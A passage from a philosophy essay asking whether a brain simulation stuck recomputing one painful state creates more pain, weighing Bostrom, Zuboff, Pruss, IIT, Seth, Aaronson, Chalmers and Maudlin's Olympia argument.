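As this happens, the amount of pain can fall from 1 unit to 0.3, but the pain feels exactly as bad as before. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense as when one person suffers instead of two. This is difficult to grasp, because in the case of two people we can point to someone who has been spared, whereas somebody still feels all of a pain that falls to 0.3. Bostrom also considers the possibility that there is no fact about whether the machine in the middle runs the program, but he thinks we could then use fractions to make our idea of a mind more precise. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats as unsettled the related question of whether pains of the same intensity can differ in how conscious they are.

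If Bostrom is right, counting passes is not enough to measure the pain in a stuck simulator. Over a million passes, a machine with reliable chips might produce a million pains and one with unreliable chips only 850,000, even if, by extraordinary luck, both wrote the same numbers to memory every time. Unification doesn't avoid the problem, because it arises even for a single unreliable machine with no duplicates to count.

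### Zuboff's case for a single experience

Bostrom found only one philosopher who had taken a side in print, Arnold Zuboff of University College London, who had argued for Unification. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) asks you to imagine that a mad scientist has put your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. The scientist feeds both brains the signals that your own would have received from your eyes and body, so it seems to you that you are still reading.

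The scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, too quickly to disturb either brain's activity. Surely this does not move you to the other end of the table. He then swaps the other three quarters one at a time, and if the first swap didn't move you, there is no reason for any of these to. But now all the matter that was on the left is on the right. If he had swapped the whole brains at once, we would have said that you had moved. Both procedures leave everything in the same arrangement, and Zuboff doubts that how the matter got there could determine which end of the table you are at. He concludes that there was only ever one experience, which both brains had.

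Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one for each brain. The number is the same whether we say at the end that the brains have changed places or that they have exchanged all their matter. This seems right. If two identical ships exchanged planks one by one, people would argue about which ship was which, but they would agree that there had always been two.

To argue that experiences differ from ships, Zuboff compares them to novels. A bookshop may have two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, but there is only one novel and only one Huckleberry Finn. If someone cuts both copies down the spine and swaps their first halves, the novel stays the same even though the copies have changed. If fire destroys one copy, the novel survives in the other. He thinks brains are like the copies and an experience is like the novel.

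He applies this to time as well, calling an experience "a universal across times as well as across brains." In his view, if a meteorite killed you halfway through reading a sentence, and a brain elsewhere in the universe had the experience of reading the rest, your reading would continue, even if that brain had existed billions of years earlier. Each pass of the stuck simulator would then be another instance of the same experience.

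A pain seems more like a performance than like a novel, though. A choir that sings the same hymn on two Sundays gives two performances of it. A pain also happens at a certain time, and we object to its happening. If O'Shaughnessy is right that experiences are processes, we should expect pains to resemble performances in this way, since a process can take place more than once.

An article from the Essentia Foundation defends Zuboff with the question of what would make two identical experiences distinct. Two copies of a book can be exactly alike and still be distinct because they are in different places. An experience doesn't seem to have a location in that way, and nothing in the stuck person's pain shows whether it belongs to the seventh pass or the eighth. A supporter of Duplication can answer that each pain happens where and when its pass does. So the two sides disagree about whether an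 experience is an event in a machine, with a time and place, or only what that event is like for the person having it.

Zuboff's other argument is about luck. If you walk into a room and find a thousand coins all showing heads, you should suspect that each has two heads, because fair coins would land that way only once in 2<sup>1000</sup> times. He applies the same reasoning to your existence, which would be incredibly lucky if only one particular collection of matter could have been you, but much less so if any brain with the right pattern would have been you. He later dropped the requirement of a pattern and concluded that every conscious being is the same person.

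Even if this argument works, it is about whose experiences they are, not how many there are. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* describes his position as more a theory of personal identity than of consciousness. One person can have a headache on Monday and an identical one on Tuesday, so a million pains don't become one just because the same person has them all. The argument about luck therefore supports Unification less than the comparison with novels does.

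### Replies from the Everything mailing list

Members of the Everything list, an online group for theories on which all possible worlds exist, discussed Bostrom's paper. Marchal (2008), in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, called the argument from an infinite universe "not an argument, but wishful thinking." If every possible experience does exist, objecting that this would be bad for ethics doesn't change that.

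The complaint is partly fair, because we can't usually show that a claim is false by pointing out that we would prefer it to be. But Bostrom suggests that what we mean by the number of experiences may depend partly on how that number bears on ethics and evidence. If so, we have some reason to doubt a way of counting that implies torture would add no pain. The complaint has more force if the number of experiences is fixed independently of anything we care about.

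Bruno Marchal was objecting only to this argument and was not defending Unification. In the same message he wrote that Bostrom's defence of Duplication is valid for someone who believes that experience depends on physical things. He himself starts from abstract computations, specifically everything that a universal dovetailer would compute. This is a program that runs every possible program by doing a little of each in turn. Some histories are common among these computations and others are rare, and he thinks this is enough to preserve ethics. His idea seems to be that every pain occurs somewhere, but an action can still make pain a common or a rare continuation of a given situation.

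Marchal detaches experience from machines because of a thought experiment about a woman called Alice, whose dream takes place in a network of optical gates. The gates begin to fail, and someone projects a film of their earlier activity onto the network to supply the missing signals. When every gate has failed, only the film is left. Marchal asks whether someone who accepts both computationalism and the physical basis of experience must say that projecting a film makes Alice dream. He thinks it is better to give up the physical basis.

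Marchal attaches weight to whole histories rather than instantaneous states, and he thinks that Duplication can then be seen as a consequence of computationalism. But these histories are abstract, so on his theory the stuck simulator's repeated passes seem to add nothing. They don't extend the person's history, and the abstract computation that leads through the moment of pain is the same whether a machine performs it once, a million times or never. Another member of the list did side with Unification, arguing that every conscious state already occurs infinitely often, so copying a brain doesn't change how common its state is.

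A supporter of Unification might borrow Marchal's idea of weight without the rest of his theory. There would be one experience of reading 2.7 and one of reading 3.1, but the first would have more weight because more astronomers had it. That would answer Bostrom's argument from evidence. But if physical repetition adds weight, then a million passes give the stuck person's pain a million times the weight that one pass does, and the view becomes hard to tell from Duplication. To avoid this, the supporter must say that weight comes from something an operator can't change by rerunning the machine, as in Marchal's own theory, but then it is unclear why leaving the machine running should ever matter.

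Kelly (2009), in *Consciousness is information?*, proposed on the same list that consciousness belongs to the information a computation produces, not to the process of producing it. On this view too, a million passes would add no experience beyond the first, because every pass produces the same information. But the information remains when the processors stop, so a stored file of a happy brain would apparently be happy too. Most people would take this as a reason to attribute the experience to the process instead, which happens a million times.

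Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes this idea to its conclusion. A simulated man counts aloud while his creator computes the moments of his life at long intervals and out of order, and the simulated man notices nothing wrong. The creator comes to believe that a mind's moments fit together without a machine to connect them. He later starts a simulated world on a real computer and shuts it down soon afterwards, expecting its inhabitants to carry on. If he is right, neither recomputing a moment of pain nor switching off the machine changes how much pain is felt.

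### Pruss on counting minds

Duplication and Unification both assume that the right kind of computation produces a definite number of experiences. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism gets this number wrong. Functionalism is the view that anything is a mind if its parts respond to their inputs and connect to each other in the right way, whatever they are made of. Computationalism, as described here, is a form of functionalism.

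Alexander Pruss imagines a universe containing one thinking mind and adds an exact duplicate far away. There should now be two minds. But each part of the first mind can be paired with its counterpart in the second, and each pair treated as a single part. A pair is in a given state when both its members are in that state, and it counts as broken if they ever differ. They never differ, so the pairs form a third system with the same organisation as the original. If organisation is enough to make a mind, the third system is a mind too.

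The natural objection is that two distant objects aren't one working part. Pruss answers that functionalists aren't supposed to care how a part does its job, and that the components of a real part might communicate by radio. He also adds a guard who watches both minds and will blow them up if they ever diverge, so a disagreement would destroy the system. If the guard makes the pairs into a mind, someone who watches but never intervenes has created a new thinker. The unused safeguard in the simulator raises much the same doubt.

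With more duplicates, the problem grows quickly. Pruss discusses only two, but any group of matching machines can form a composite in his way. With *n* machines, there are

2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1

ways to choose a group of one or more. Two machines give three minds, three give seven, and ten give 1,023. So a room of ten computers that each calculate one painful moment would contain 1,023 pains. If composites could also spread their work over time, a million passes on one machine would give a number with more than 300,000 digits.

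Nobody should believe that grouping computations together creates more experience, but a functionalist may not have to. Two clocks that always agree could count as a third clock, which shows noon when both of them do and is broken when they differ, but it would be silly to say that this adds timekeeping to the room. A supporter of Duplication can likewise count only the computations that physically take place, not the ways of grouping them. That rule is sensible, but it depends on the physical machinery, and functionalism was attractive because it let us ignore such details.

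Pruss considers the reply that there is only one mind, which is close to Unification, and rejects it because the duplicates might diverge later. If the two are one mind today, and each remains the same mind tomorrow, then they must still be one mind tomorrow, even if they are then thinking different things. This problem is serious for a theory about continuing minds but less serious for a theory about momentary experiences, since two people could share an experience today and have different ones tomorrow. The stuck simulator's passes also never diverge, because when the swap comes there is only one next state and one person who goes on from it.

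Like Bostrom, Pruss imagines turning one electronic mind into two. He doubles every chip and wire, then cuts through the soldered joints one at a time. He asks how many cuts it takes to make a second mind, and sees no answer that isn't arbitrary. He also rules out a half-formed mind, because the second mind either thinks the same sophisticated thoughts as the first or doesn't think at all. Bostrom would say that it can think exactly those thoughts and still exist only to a degree. Fractional quantities are therefore Duplication's best defense against Pruss's argument, although they also make the view hard to believe.

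Pruss concludes that we should abandon standard functionalism. He allows that a functionalist could avoid this conclusion if every physical mind had to contain an element of chance, because the composites would then behave differently from the originals. That wouldn't help here, because the simulator is deterministic and so would contain no mind even when it ran normally.

### A million passes of one pain

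Suppose again that each pass takes the computer one second and covers a thousandth of a second of the person's life. A million passes take about eleven and a half days. If each pass produces a separate pain that lasts as long as the step it covers, Duplication implies a total of a thousand seconds of pain, or nearly seventeen minutes. It implies eleven and a half days of pain only if each pain lasts as long as the computer takes to calculate it.

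An operator who accepts Duplication should stop the machine as soon as possible, because on that view the millionth pass is as painful as the first. The simulated person will remember only a single moment, so their report won't help show that the operator was right.

If Unification is true, the eleven days contain one moment of pain, which the person would have had even if the machine had worked properly. The operator therefore causes no further pain by waiting to fix the fault. But Unification also implies that if another machine has already run the same moment, even the first pass causes no new pain, so the operator could start the simulation without adding any.

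Under Unification, small differences between passes can also greatly change the number of pains. Suppose the operator changes the colour of the simulated wallpaper before each pass, just enough for the person to see it differently. The experiences are no longer identical, so there are now a million pains instead of one, although the wallpaper has nothing to do with what hurts. Under Duplication, there are a million pains whether or not the wallpaper changes.

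## The view that a simulated state is not felt at all, repeated or not

Opponents of computationalism think a simulator feels no pain, whether it is stuck on one state or running normally, but their reasons differ. Some believe that feeling depends on the biology and physics of living brains. Under integrated information theory, feeling depends on physical wiring, which could be silicon. Aaronson has suggested that nothing can be conscious if someone could rewind it. A person can accept any one of these views and reject the other two.

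### Timing and electrical rhythms

Discussions of brain simulation often assume a perfect copy, but the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), doubts that "perfect" has a clear meaning here. If an artificial process takes a millisecond longer than the original, or two processes that used to coincide now slightly miss each other, he thinks we can say only that the copy resembles the brain to some degree. He argues that an experience that lasts a millisecond longer is a different experience, even if the person can't tell the two apart.

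Timing matters to Godfrey-Smith because of how brains may work. He draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies. Brain cells send each other brief electrical signals called spikes, but electrical rhythms also spread across large parts of the brain. The rhythms make cells more or less ready to fire, and the firing in turn alters the rhythms. If a cell fires slightly later, it acts as part of a different group of cells. Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim to know that experience depends on all this, but he would bet that it does.

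A programmer could add the rhythms to the state array as more numbers, but Godfrey-Smith thinks this would only represent them. In his view, you can't reproduce the rhythms with "a bunch of memory addresses that form a coordinate system", however quickly you write values to them. He thinks the machine would need a physical version of the process, whose parts affect one another as the parts of a brain do. The simulator in the thought experiment is almost exactly what he rules out. If he is right, an ordinary run only describes someone's agony, and the stuck machine repeatedly rewrites one small part of that description.

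This gives a computationalist a good reason to include the rhythms in the simulation. It is less clear why a calculation that captured all their effects would leave out the feeling. Godfrey-Smith admits he can't show that minds need biological material. He aims only to show that the usual reasons for thinking they don't are poor.

### Order without speed

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computers and brains differ in how they relate to time. An algorithm fixes only the order of its steps, so it would be the same algorithm whether a microsecond or a million years passed between two of them. A brain could not pause for a million years between two states, because its cells must work constantly to avoid falling apart. Seth also thinks that experience flows rather than jumping from state to state, so a sequence of states alone does not fully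 capture it.

The stuck simulator illustrates the first point. The brain's algorithm requires state *B* to follow state *A*, and *B* follows *A* whether the simulator computes *A* once or recomputes it all weekend before the swap. If the pain depends only on that order, the recomputing can't add to it. Anyone who thinks it adds pain has to point to something physical that happens in the machine over those two days.

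Supporters of Duplication can do that, since the chips are working the whole time. Seth himself says that computers exist in time, even though computation doesn't. But he says a computer uses energy to keep its ones as ones and its zeros as zeros, while a living cell uses energy to go on existing.

In a longer paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks emotions and moods arise as the brain predicts and controls the condition of the body, and that they feel good or bad because the body can be doing well or badly. This regulation extends down to single cells. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism.

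If the simulated person's virtual heart stops, nothing in the computer dies, and the program keeps updating the simulated body for as long as the computer has power. If pain is part of a living thing's effort to stay alive, it is hard to see how a computer that makes no such effort could feel it.

That may explain why animals evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't show that only mortal things can feel it. Seth says he has no conclusive argument and that his view is still a minority one.

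Seth also points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A common reply is that it wets the people in the simulation. He answers that this assumes those people can feel, which is the point in dispute. He is right about that, but the comparison with rain doesn't settle the matter, because a simulated pocket calculator really does add. To draw a conclusion from the comparison, we would already need to know whether pain is more like rain or more like addition.

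Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, say that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify the causal organisation it lacks. They don't claim that every simulation is conscious. In their view, the machine's own states have to affect one another as the brain's do, including when someone interferes with them, and it isn't enough for an observer to label some numbers as voltages.

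Kanai and Ma's main example has two variables that keep updating each other. One machine stores each variable in the same register throughout. Another produces the same output using new components for every step. An engineer can hold a variable fixed in the first machine by clamping one register, but in the second she would have to clamp a different component at every step. Kanai and Ma conclude that the machines have different causal organisation despite their identical output, and leave open whether the difference matters to consciousness.

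The brain simulator falls between the two, since its arrays take turns holding each cell's voltage. To hold one voltage constant, the engineer would have to clamp two places in memory. It would be surprising if this kept the simulated person from feeling anything, and a programmer could avoid the need for a second clamp by copying each new state back into the same block. But the example shows that "the same organisation" needs a precise meaning before anyone can say whether a simulation has it.

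Godfrey-Smith doesn't accept that the burden of proof lies with people who think biological details matter. Supporters of integrated information theory have less reason to object to Kanai and Ma's demand, because they can say exactly what they think a computer lacks.

### Integrated information theory on simulated brains

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) holds that a system is conscious if it affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. The test is to imagine cutting the system in two and ask how much less its present state would then constrain its own past and future. If some cut makes no difference, the system is only a collection of parts and has no experience of its own. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), measures how much the whole adds.

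Two systems can do the same things and still differ in Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks, each with three on-off units, that behave identically but are wired differently. In one of them, the first unit affects the other two, but neither affects it. That network splits into smaller systems with little integrated information. According to IIT, the three networks therefore differ in experience.

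Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a simple computer that simulates other systems. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises one of their examples. A network of four logic gates forms a single whole with integrated information above zero. A computer built from 117 gates can simulate the network exactly, but the computer as a whole has no integrated information. Some small groups of gates inside it have a little, but their structure is unrelated to the four-gate network and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

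If a larger computer is like this one, the simulated person's agony makes no difference to what the hardware feels, if it feels anything. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), suspect that an ordinary computer would break down into many tiny systems, each existing on the very short timescale of the computer's clock. Recomputing a state a million times might then involve a great many brief experiences, but they would be no more painful if the program were simulating torture than if it were simulating a picnic.

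*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that, under IIT, a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's. An engineer could therefore create someone who feels pain by building an artificial cell for every neuron and connecting the cells as neurons are connected in a brain. Simulating those cells on an ordinary computer would not create anyone who feels anything.

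The result about computers is deduced from IIT, so it can be no more certain than the theory. Findlay and colleagues derived it for very small systems, and they say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate our neurons without reproducing our experience.

### The idle grid

IIT also implies that a system can be conscious while nothing in it changes. If two lamps each copy the other's last state once a second, and both are off, they stay off forever. But each still affects the other, because if someone turned one on, the other would light one second later. If someone cut the wires between them, the lamps would look the same, but neither would affect the other. In IIT, consciousness depends on how a system's present state constrains its past and future, and a lamp that is off can constrain them as well as one that is on.

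Aaronson thought this sort of reasoning led to absurd results. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he objected that a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would, if large enough, have far more integrated information than a human brain. So would a large square grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. If every gate in the grid is at 0, every gate will be at 0 at the next step too, so the grid will stay at this fixed point until someone disturbs it.

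In a reply that Aaronson published with *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious even when idle. He advised Aaronson in its title to stare at a blank wall and reconsider. Someone who does this sees very little happening but still experiences space, in which every part of the wall lies next to other parts. Tononi thinks a grid has the right structure for that kind of experience.

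Aaronson replied that seeing a wall can feel like something even if being a wall doesn't. The researcher Virgil Griffith complained that Tononi had never confused the two, and Aaronson agreed in *Integrated Information Theory*. Their disagreement is about evidence. Aaronson thinks a theory of consciousness has to get the obvious cases right before we trust it with hard ones, and an idle grid seems to him obviously unconscious. Tononi would give up that intuition before he gave up the theory.

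If Tononi is right, the frozen-time objection fails, because the grid feels something without passing through different states. An artificial brain with the right wiring could likewise keep feeling a pain while staying in one state, as long as its parts could still respond. If an operator held the brain in that state by jamming every cell, the parts could no longer respond, just as if the wires between the lamps had been cut, and the pain would probably end. O'Shaughnessy's being at absolute zero would feel nothing for the same reason.

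IIT therefore doesn't support the view that a simulated person feels pain in an ordinary run but stops feeling it when the program gets stuck on one state. The theory implies that there was no pain in the ordinary run either, and that a suitable machine could feel pain without changing state at all. Both results follow from the same principle, so it would be awkward to cite IIT against simulated minds and then dismiss the idle grid as a curiosity.

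### Minds that nobody could rewind

Aaronson has his own reason to doubt that a simulated brain is conscious. According to Popular Science's *Is A Simulated Brain Conscious?*, he proposes that conscious things are locked into the arrow of time, so that nobody could return them to an earlier state. Anyone with a backup could return a simulated brain to an exact earlier state, but nobody could do this to a human brain, because tiny quantum events that no one can measure or copy help to determine exactly what happens in it next.

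Aaronson was trying to avoid some strange consequences of treating minds as software. If a program can be a mind, it is hard to see why a notebook couldn't be one too. Given enough paper, someone could write down a response to everything that might ever happen to a person, and the notebook would be a mind even while nobody was reading it. An encrypted program might be thinking even though its output looked like gibberish. A simulator that keeps recomputing one state could be added to this list, and Aaronson's proposal deals with all of these cases at once.

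The stuck simulator fails his test because every pass starts from the same stored state, with no trace of earlier passes. An ordinary run fails as well, because an operator could save the state and reload it later. But it is odd for whether a pain is felt to depend on an operator's ability to save and reload the state, which the operator may never use.

A defender can say that what matters is whether events that nobody could copy or undo help to shape the person's thoughts and feelings, and that the backup is only a sign that they don't. This seems a better version of the proposal. It also explains why heating the room isn't enough, even though that is hard to undo. Engineers design chips so that stray heat doesn't change the numbers in memory, and the simulated person consists only of those numbers.

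Aaronson doesn't rule out conscious machines. He thinks a quantum computer, or perhaps even a sufficiently complex ordinary one, might be as locked into the arrow of time as we are, but he doesn't think this would be enough to make it conscious.

The proposal removes many puzzles, but that is weak evidence that it is true. Marchal's complaint about wishful thinking, made against Bostrom, applies here too. We would also want some evidence that uncopyable events in the brain affect whether a toothache hurts. Özkural wrote in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2018) that there seemed to be no evidence that quantum randomness plays a role in the nervous system. Aaronson stresses how speculative the subject is.

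### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

The best-known argument on the other side is based on a brain that gradually becomes a simulation. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), David Chalmers imagines tiny robots that each attach to one neuron, learn how it behaves and then replace it, until no neurons are left. The robots might send the neurons' work by radio to a computer outside the skull. Each replacement does exactly what the old cell did, so the person behaves the same way throughout. If they had a toothache at the start, they keep complaining about it.

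Chalmers sees three possibilities for the person's consciousness. The first is that it vanishes suddenly when one part is replaced. We can then divide that replacement into ten smaller ones. Either consciousness fades over those ten steps or it vanishes at one of them, and we can divide that step too. If it never fades, however finely we divide the steps, it must depend entirely on one minute part, which Chalmers finds very unlikely.

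If consciousness fades, there will be people who have only a remnant of their experience, perhaps seeing in black and white, but who sincerely insist that nothing has changed. Chalmers doubts that anyone who was conscious and thinking normally could be so wrong about their own experience. That leaves the third possibility, that consciousness stays the same throughout, so he concludes that the finished simulation is conscious. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but he thinks consciousness is more like being a computer, which is a property that a simulated computer really has.

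Godfrey-Smith denies that behaviour would stay the same if artificial cells replaced living ones. An artificial cell would work slightly differently, so a word would come a millisecond late or a hand would stop a millimetre short. These differences would add up with each replacement, and experience could change or fade along with them. Seth gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes. An artificial cell would need to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. He thinks we learn little about our own world by imagining that engineers have solved problems they never could.

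Chalmers says he is assuming that such replacements are possible. Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only systems with neurons are conscious. Under the principle, systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, but the laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the organisation that neurons have. Godfrey-Smith could therefore accept the principle and still expect the simulator to feel nothing.

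Small differences in timing aren't enough to support this reply, though. A fever or a strong coffee probably alters the timing of a brain by more than a millisecond, and people stay conscious through both. If the differences grow large, the person's friends will notice something wrong and Chalmers's argument won't apply. But if they stay small, the reply implies that someone could lose all feeling with no outward sign except reaching a millimetre short of their cup, which is nearly as hard to believe as the case Chalmers described.

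Seth also cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it should prove. Anyone who thinks that feeling depends on living tissue will expect it to change as the tissue is lost, and experience can change without the person noticing. Özkural suggests something similar, although he thinks a simulated brain probably does feel something. He compares it to a digital copy of a 35mm film, which keeps the picture but not the texture. The simulated person wouldn't notice the new texture because their memories would have it too. If so, the stuck simulator might contain an experience that differs from human pain in ways the simulated person could never report.

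Under IIT, whether the toothache continues depends on where the neurons' replacements are. Chalmers allows them to be silicon circuits inside the head or processes in a computer connected by radio. If the circuits affect one another physically as neurons do, the toothache can continue. If an ordinary computer replaces the neurons, the toothache should eventually disappear while the person goes on complaining about it. Chalmers finds this mismatch between experience and behaviour extremely implausible, but supporters of IIT already accept that systems can behave identically and differ in experience.

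Aaronson's proposal allows two answers. He could say that no robot could predict exactly how a neuron will behave, because uncopyable quantum events affect the neuron. Or he could accept that the replacements work and say that consciousness disappears as an operator becomes able to save and reload more of the brain. The first answer is safer, because the second would require him to explain how much of a brain someone must be able to rewind before the pain stops.

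Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies only to a simulation that moves from one state to the next. It depends on the person acting and speaking normally at every stage, and the person in the stuck simulator does neither. Someone could accept that a toothache survives the replacement of the last neuron and still think that it stops when the program fails to swap in the next state.

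## Whether repeating a computation still counts as computing

When the toy simulator gets stuck at 2, the first pass squares 2 and writes 4 in the next array. Every later pass overwrites that 4 with another 4, so the memory is the same after a million passes as after one.

One could argue that only the first pass computes anything, and that later passes just retrace the result, like a student tracing over a finished sum. Playing back a recording also produces the right numbers without working them out. If the later passes resemble playback, a computationalist who thinks that recordings feel nothing can say the same about a simulator that keeps recomputing one state.

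But the processor does the sum on every pass, unlike a student who traces over an answer. A repeated pass differs from the first only at the end, when it writes a number to a memory cell that already holds it. An operator could remove this difference by wiping the next array before each pass, so that 4 always replaced 0. It is hard to believe that erasing an answer nobody reads could bring back a pain. An ordinary run also rewrites many numbers unchanged, because most synapses keep the same strength from one millisecond to the next.

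A better test is to change the input. If someone changes the 2 in the current array to a 3, the next pass writes 9. If they make the same change on the first playback card, the next card still reads 4. The millionth pass therefore depends on the current array just as the first pass did, whereas a playback card doesn't depend on the card before it.

A system's counterfactual structure is what it would have done if its inputs or earlier states had been different. Many computationalists think this structure separates computing from merely passing through the same sequence of states. But suppose a simulation recomputes one painful state a million times, using a stored 2 that is never replaced. It isn't obvious why the pain should depend on what would have happened if that number had been different.

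### Maudlin's laziest machine

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin turned this worry into an argument against computationalism. He takes computationalists to believe that any machine running the right program on the right data has the corresponding experience, and that nothing has an experience unless it is doing some nontrivial computation. He adds his own supervenience thesis, that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences during it. So an object that doesn't affect a system can't start or stop a pain in it by being nearby. Maudlin argues that these three claims can't all be true.

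He asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" His argument doesn't assume that odd materials can't feel. For all he knows, pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, since he finds it just as mysterious that nerve cells do.

Maudlin starts with a Turing machine, a simple computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. His tape is a row of water troughs, each standing for 1 when full and 0 when empty. He calls the machine Klara and imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. We will assume that someone has a toothache when Klara runs a certain program on a certain tape.

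He rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them in order from left to right. Where Klara would go back to an earlier trough, he places a second trough further along and joins the two with a pipe. The computation is the same as before, but its results can now be produced much more simply. An arm with a hose can travel along the row, filling some troughs and knocking the drain plugs out of others, and so make every change that Klara would have made. But the arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing, and a computationalist should say that it has no toothache.

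Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and fixes it with a latch at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. A chain connects each float to a copy of Klara, which is set to the state Klara would have reached by that step and held still by a block of wood in its gears. As the arm passes, it releases the latch. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and the arm stops. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, does what the program requires for every possible tape, so it is running the program. But on the original tape, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

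The computationalist now has to say that Olympia has a toothache and the arm alone doesn't, although the same things happen in both cases and the only difference is a great deal of motionless clockwork. Maudlin also imagines hanging a thin strip of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, where it touches nothing. The copies would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should vanish. It should also vanish if the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out the blocks, even though the arm moves exactly as before.

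Maudlin rejects the reply that a difference in counterfactuals is already a difference in physical activity. In his pinball example, if you remove a few pins that the ball never goes near, it follows the same path for the same reasons, although it would have behaved differently after another kind of launch. This seems right, because if every such difference counted as a difference in activity, the supervenience thesis would have no content.

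The argument also applies to brains. Suppose that the same neurons fire in exactly the same pattern on two occasions, and that in the interval someone cuts a connection neither episode used. A computationalist may have to say that the person was conscious only the first time. An online post, *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, considers accepting this conclusion, which would mean that removing unused neurons from a torture victim could end the experience.

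The stuck simulator has a stronger claim to be computing than Olympia's arm does. The arm's motion doesn't depend on the water, whereas each pass of the simulator computes its result from the current array. Maudlin concludes that a theory of mind has to consider which causal connections are active, as well as which would be active in other circumstances. By that standard, the millionth pass counts as computing just as much as the first. The supervenience thesis also supports Duplication's starting point, that if one pass is enough for a moment of pain, so is the next.

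### Replies on behalf of counterfactuals

Computationalists can't simply ignore counterfactuals, because of an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about rocks. Suppose a program alternates between two states, *A* and *B*. A rock's exact physical condition is always changing slightly, so we can label all the conditions it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after noon *A*, and those in the second, fourth and sixth *B*. The rock has then gone through *ABABABA*, as the program requires. We can do the same for any program of this simple kind. If going through the right states were enough for a mind, a rock would have any mind that such a program could produce.

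Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the rock matches only a trace, the list of states a program goes through on one run. To run the program, a system must also be able to make the right transitions from states that never came up. He says that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same states as he does without being a cognitive system. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), he defines running a program as having a causal structure that mirrors the program's formal structure. For each rule that takes one state to another, the physical state corresponding to the first must reliably cause the physical state corresponding to the second.

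Even this condition is too easy to satisfy if a program takes no input and each of its states is a single label. Chalmers shows that any object containing a clock and a dial would run every such program. He uses "dial" for anything that stays in the state it is put in, such as a mark on a rock. He therefore requires states with many separate parts, each in its own region of the machine and able to vary independently. With 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible states, and the machine must be able to respond correctly to each. A rock is unlikely to meet this requirement, but a brain simulator with a place in memory for every number would.

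Whether the stuck simulator meets his definition depends on which part of the machine we treat as the brain. If we treat the current array as the brain's state before a step and the next array as its state after, every pass follows the brain's rules, and would have followed them from any other starting state. But if the current array is the brain throughout, as it seems natural to say, then the rules require *A* to lead to *B*, and the machine only goes from *A* to *A*. Each pass therefore computes a step of the brain's activity, but the machine as a whole is not running the brain, so people who argue over whether it is "still computing" may be talking about different things.

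None of this explains how a strip of metal that touches nothing could stop a toothache. Chalmers says in a note that Maudlin's argument deserves a thorough treatment, but he doesn't attempt one there. He argues that we can't define running a program without counterfactuals, which is a good reason to include them in a theory of computing but a weaker reason to think that pain depends on them.

Dropping the counterfactual requirement would revive the objection that even a rock computes. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a finite period, every open system (roughly, any ordinary object exposed to its surroundings) goes through the sequence of states, or trace, of a program's run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, but it is still a problem for anyone who says that a mind needs only the trace. A computationalist therefore needs a condition that is stricter than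 having the right trace but doesn't depend on parts that stay idle during the run.

One candidate is the actual influence of the input. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia computes at all, because the input to a genuine computation actively causes what the machine does. Nothing the arm finds in a trough causes it to fill that trough. In the stuck simulator, by contrast, the numbers in the current array drive the processors on every pass. In playback, the recorded states actively cause what appears next, but no state influences its successor.

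Barnes's condition depends on what counts as "active". When the arm releases a latch over a full trough, the water holds up the float. Without the water, the float would drop and the arm would stop, so the water helps keep the arm going. Barnes's condition has to treat this help as too passive to count, which is plausible but hard to explain exactly. Hardcastle also defends computationalism in *Conscious Computations*, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands how an algorithm differs from the actual computations.

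The philosopher Colin Klein keeps counterfactuals in his account of computing, but more modest ones. On his view, computing consists of changes in the machine's own material, and whether those changes are a computation depends on the material's dispositions. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water because of what it is made of, whatever objects are nearby. Similarly, a machine can run a program on some inputs without the parts it would need for all the others. For example, a calculator with a broken 7 key can still add 2 and 3.

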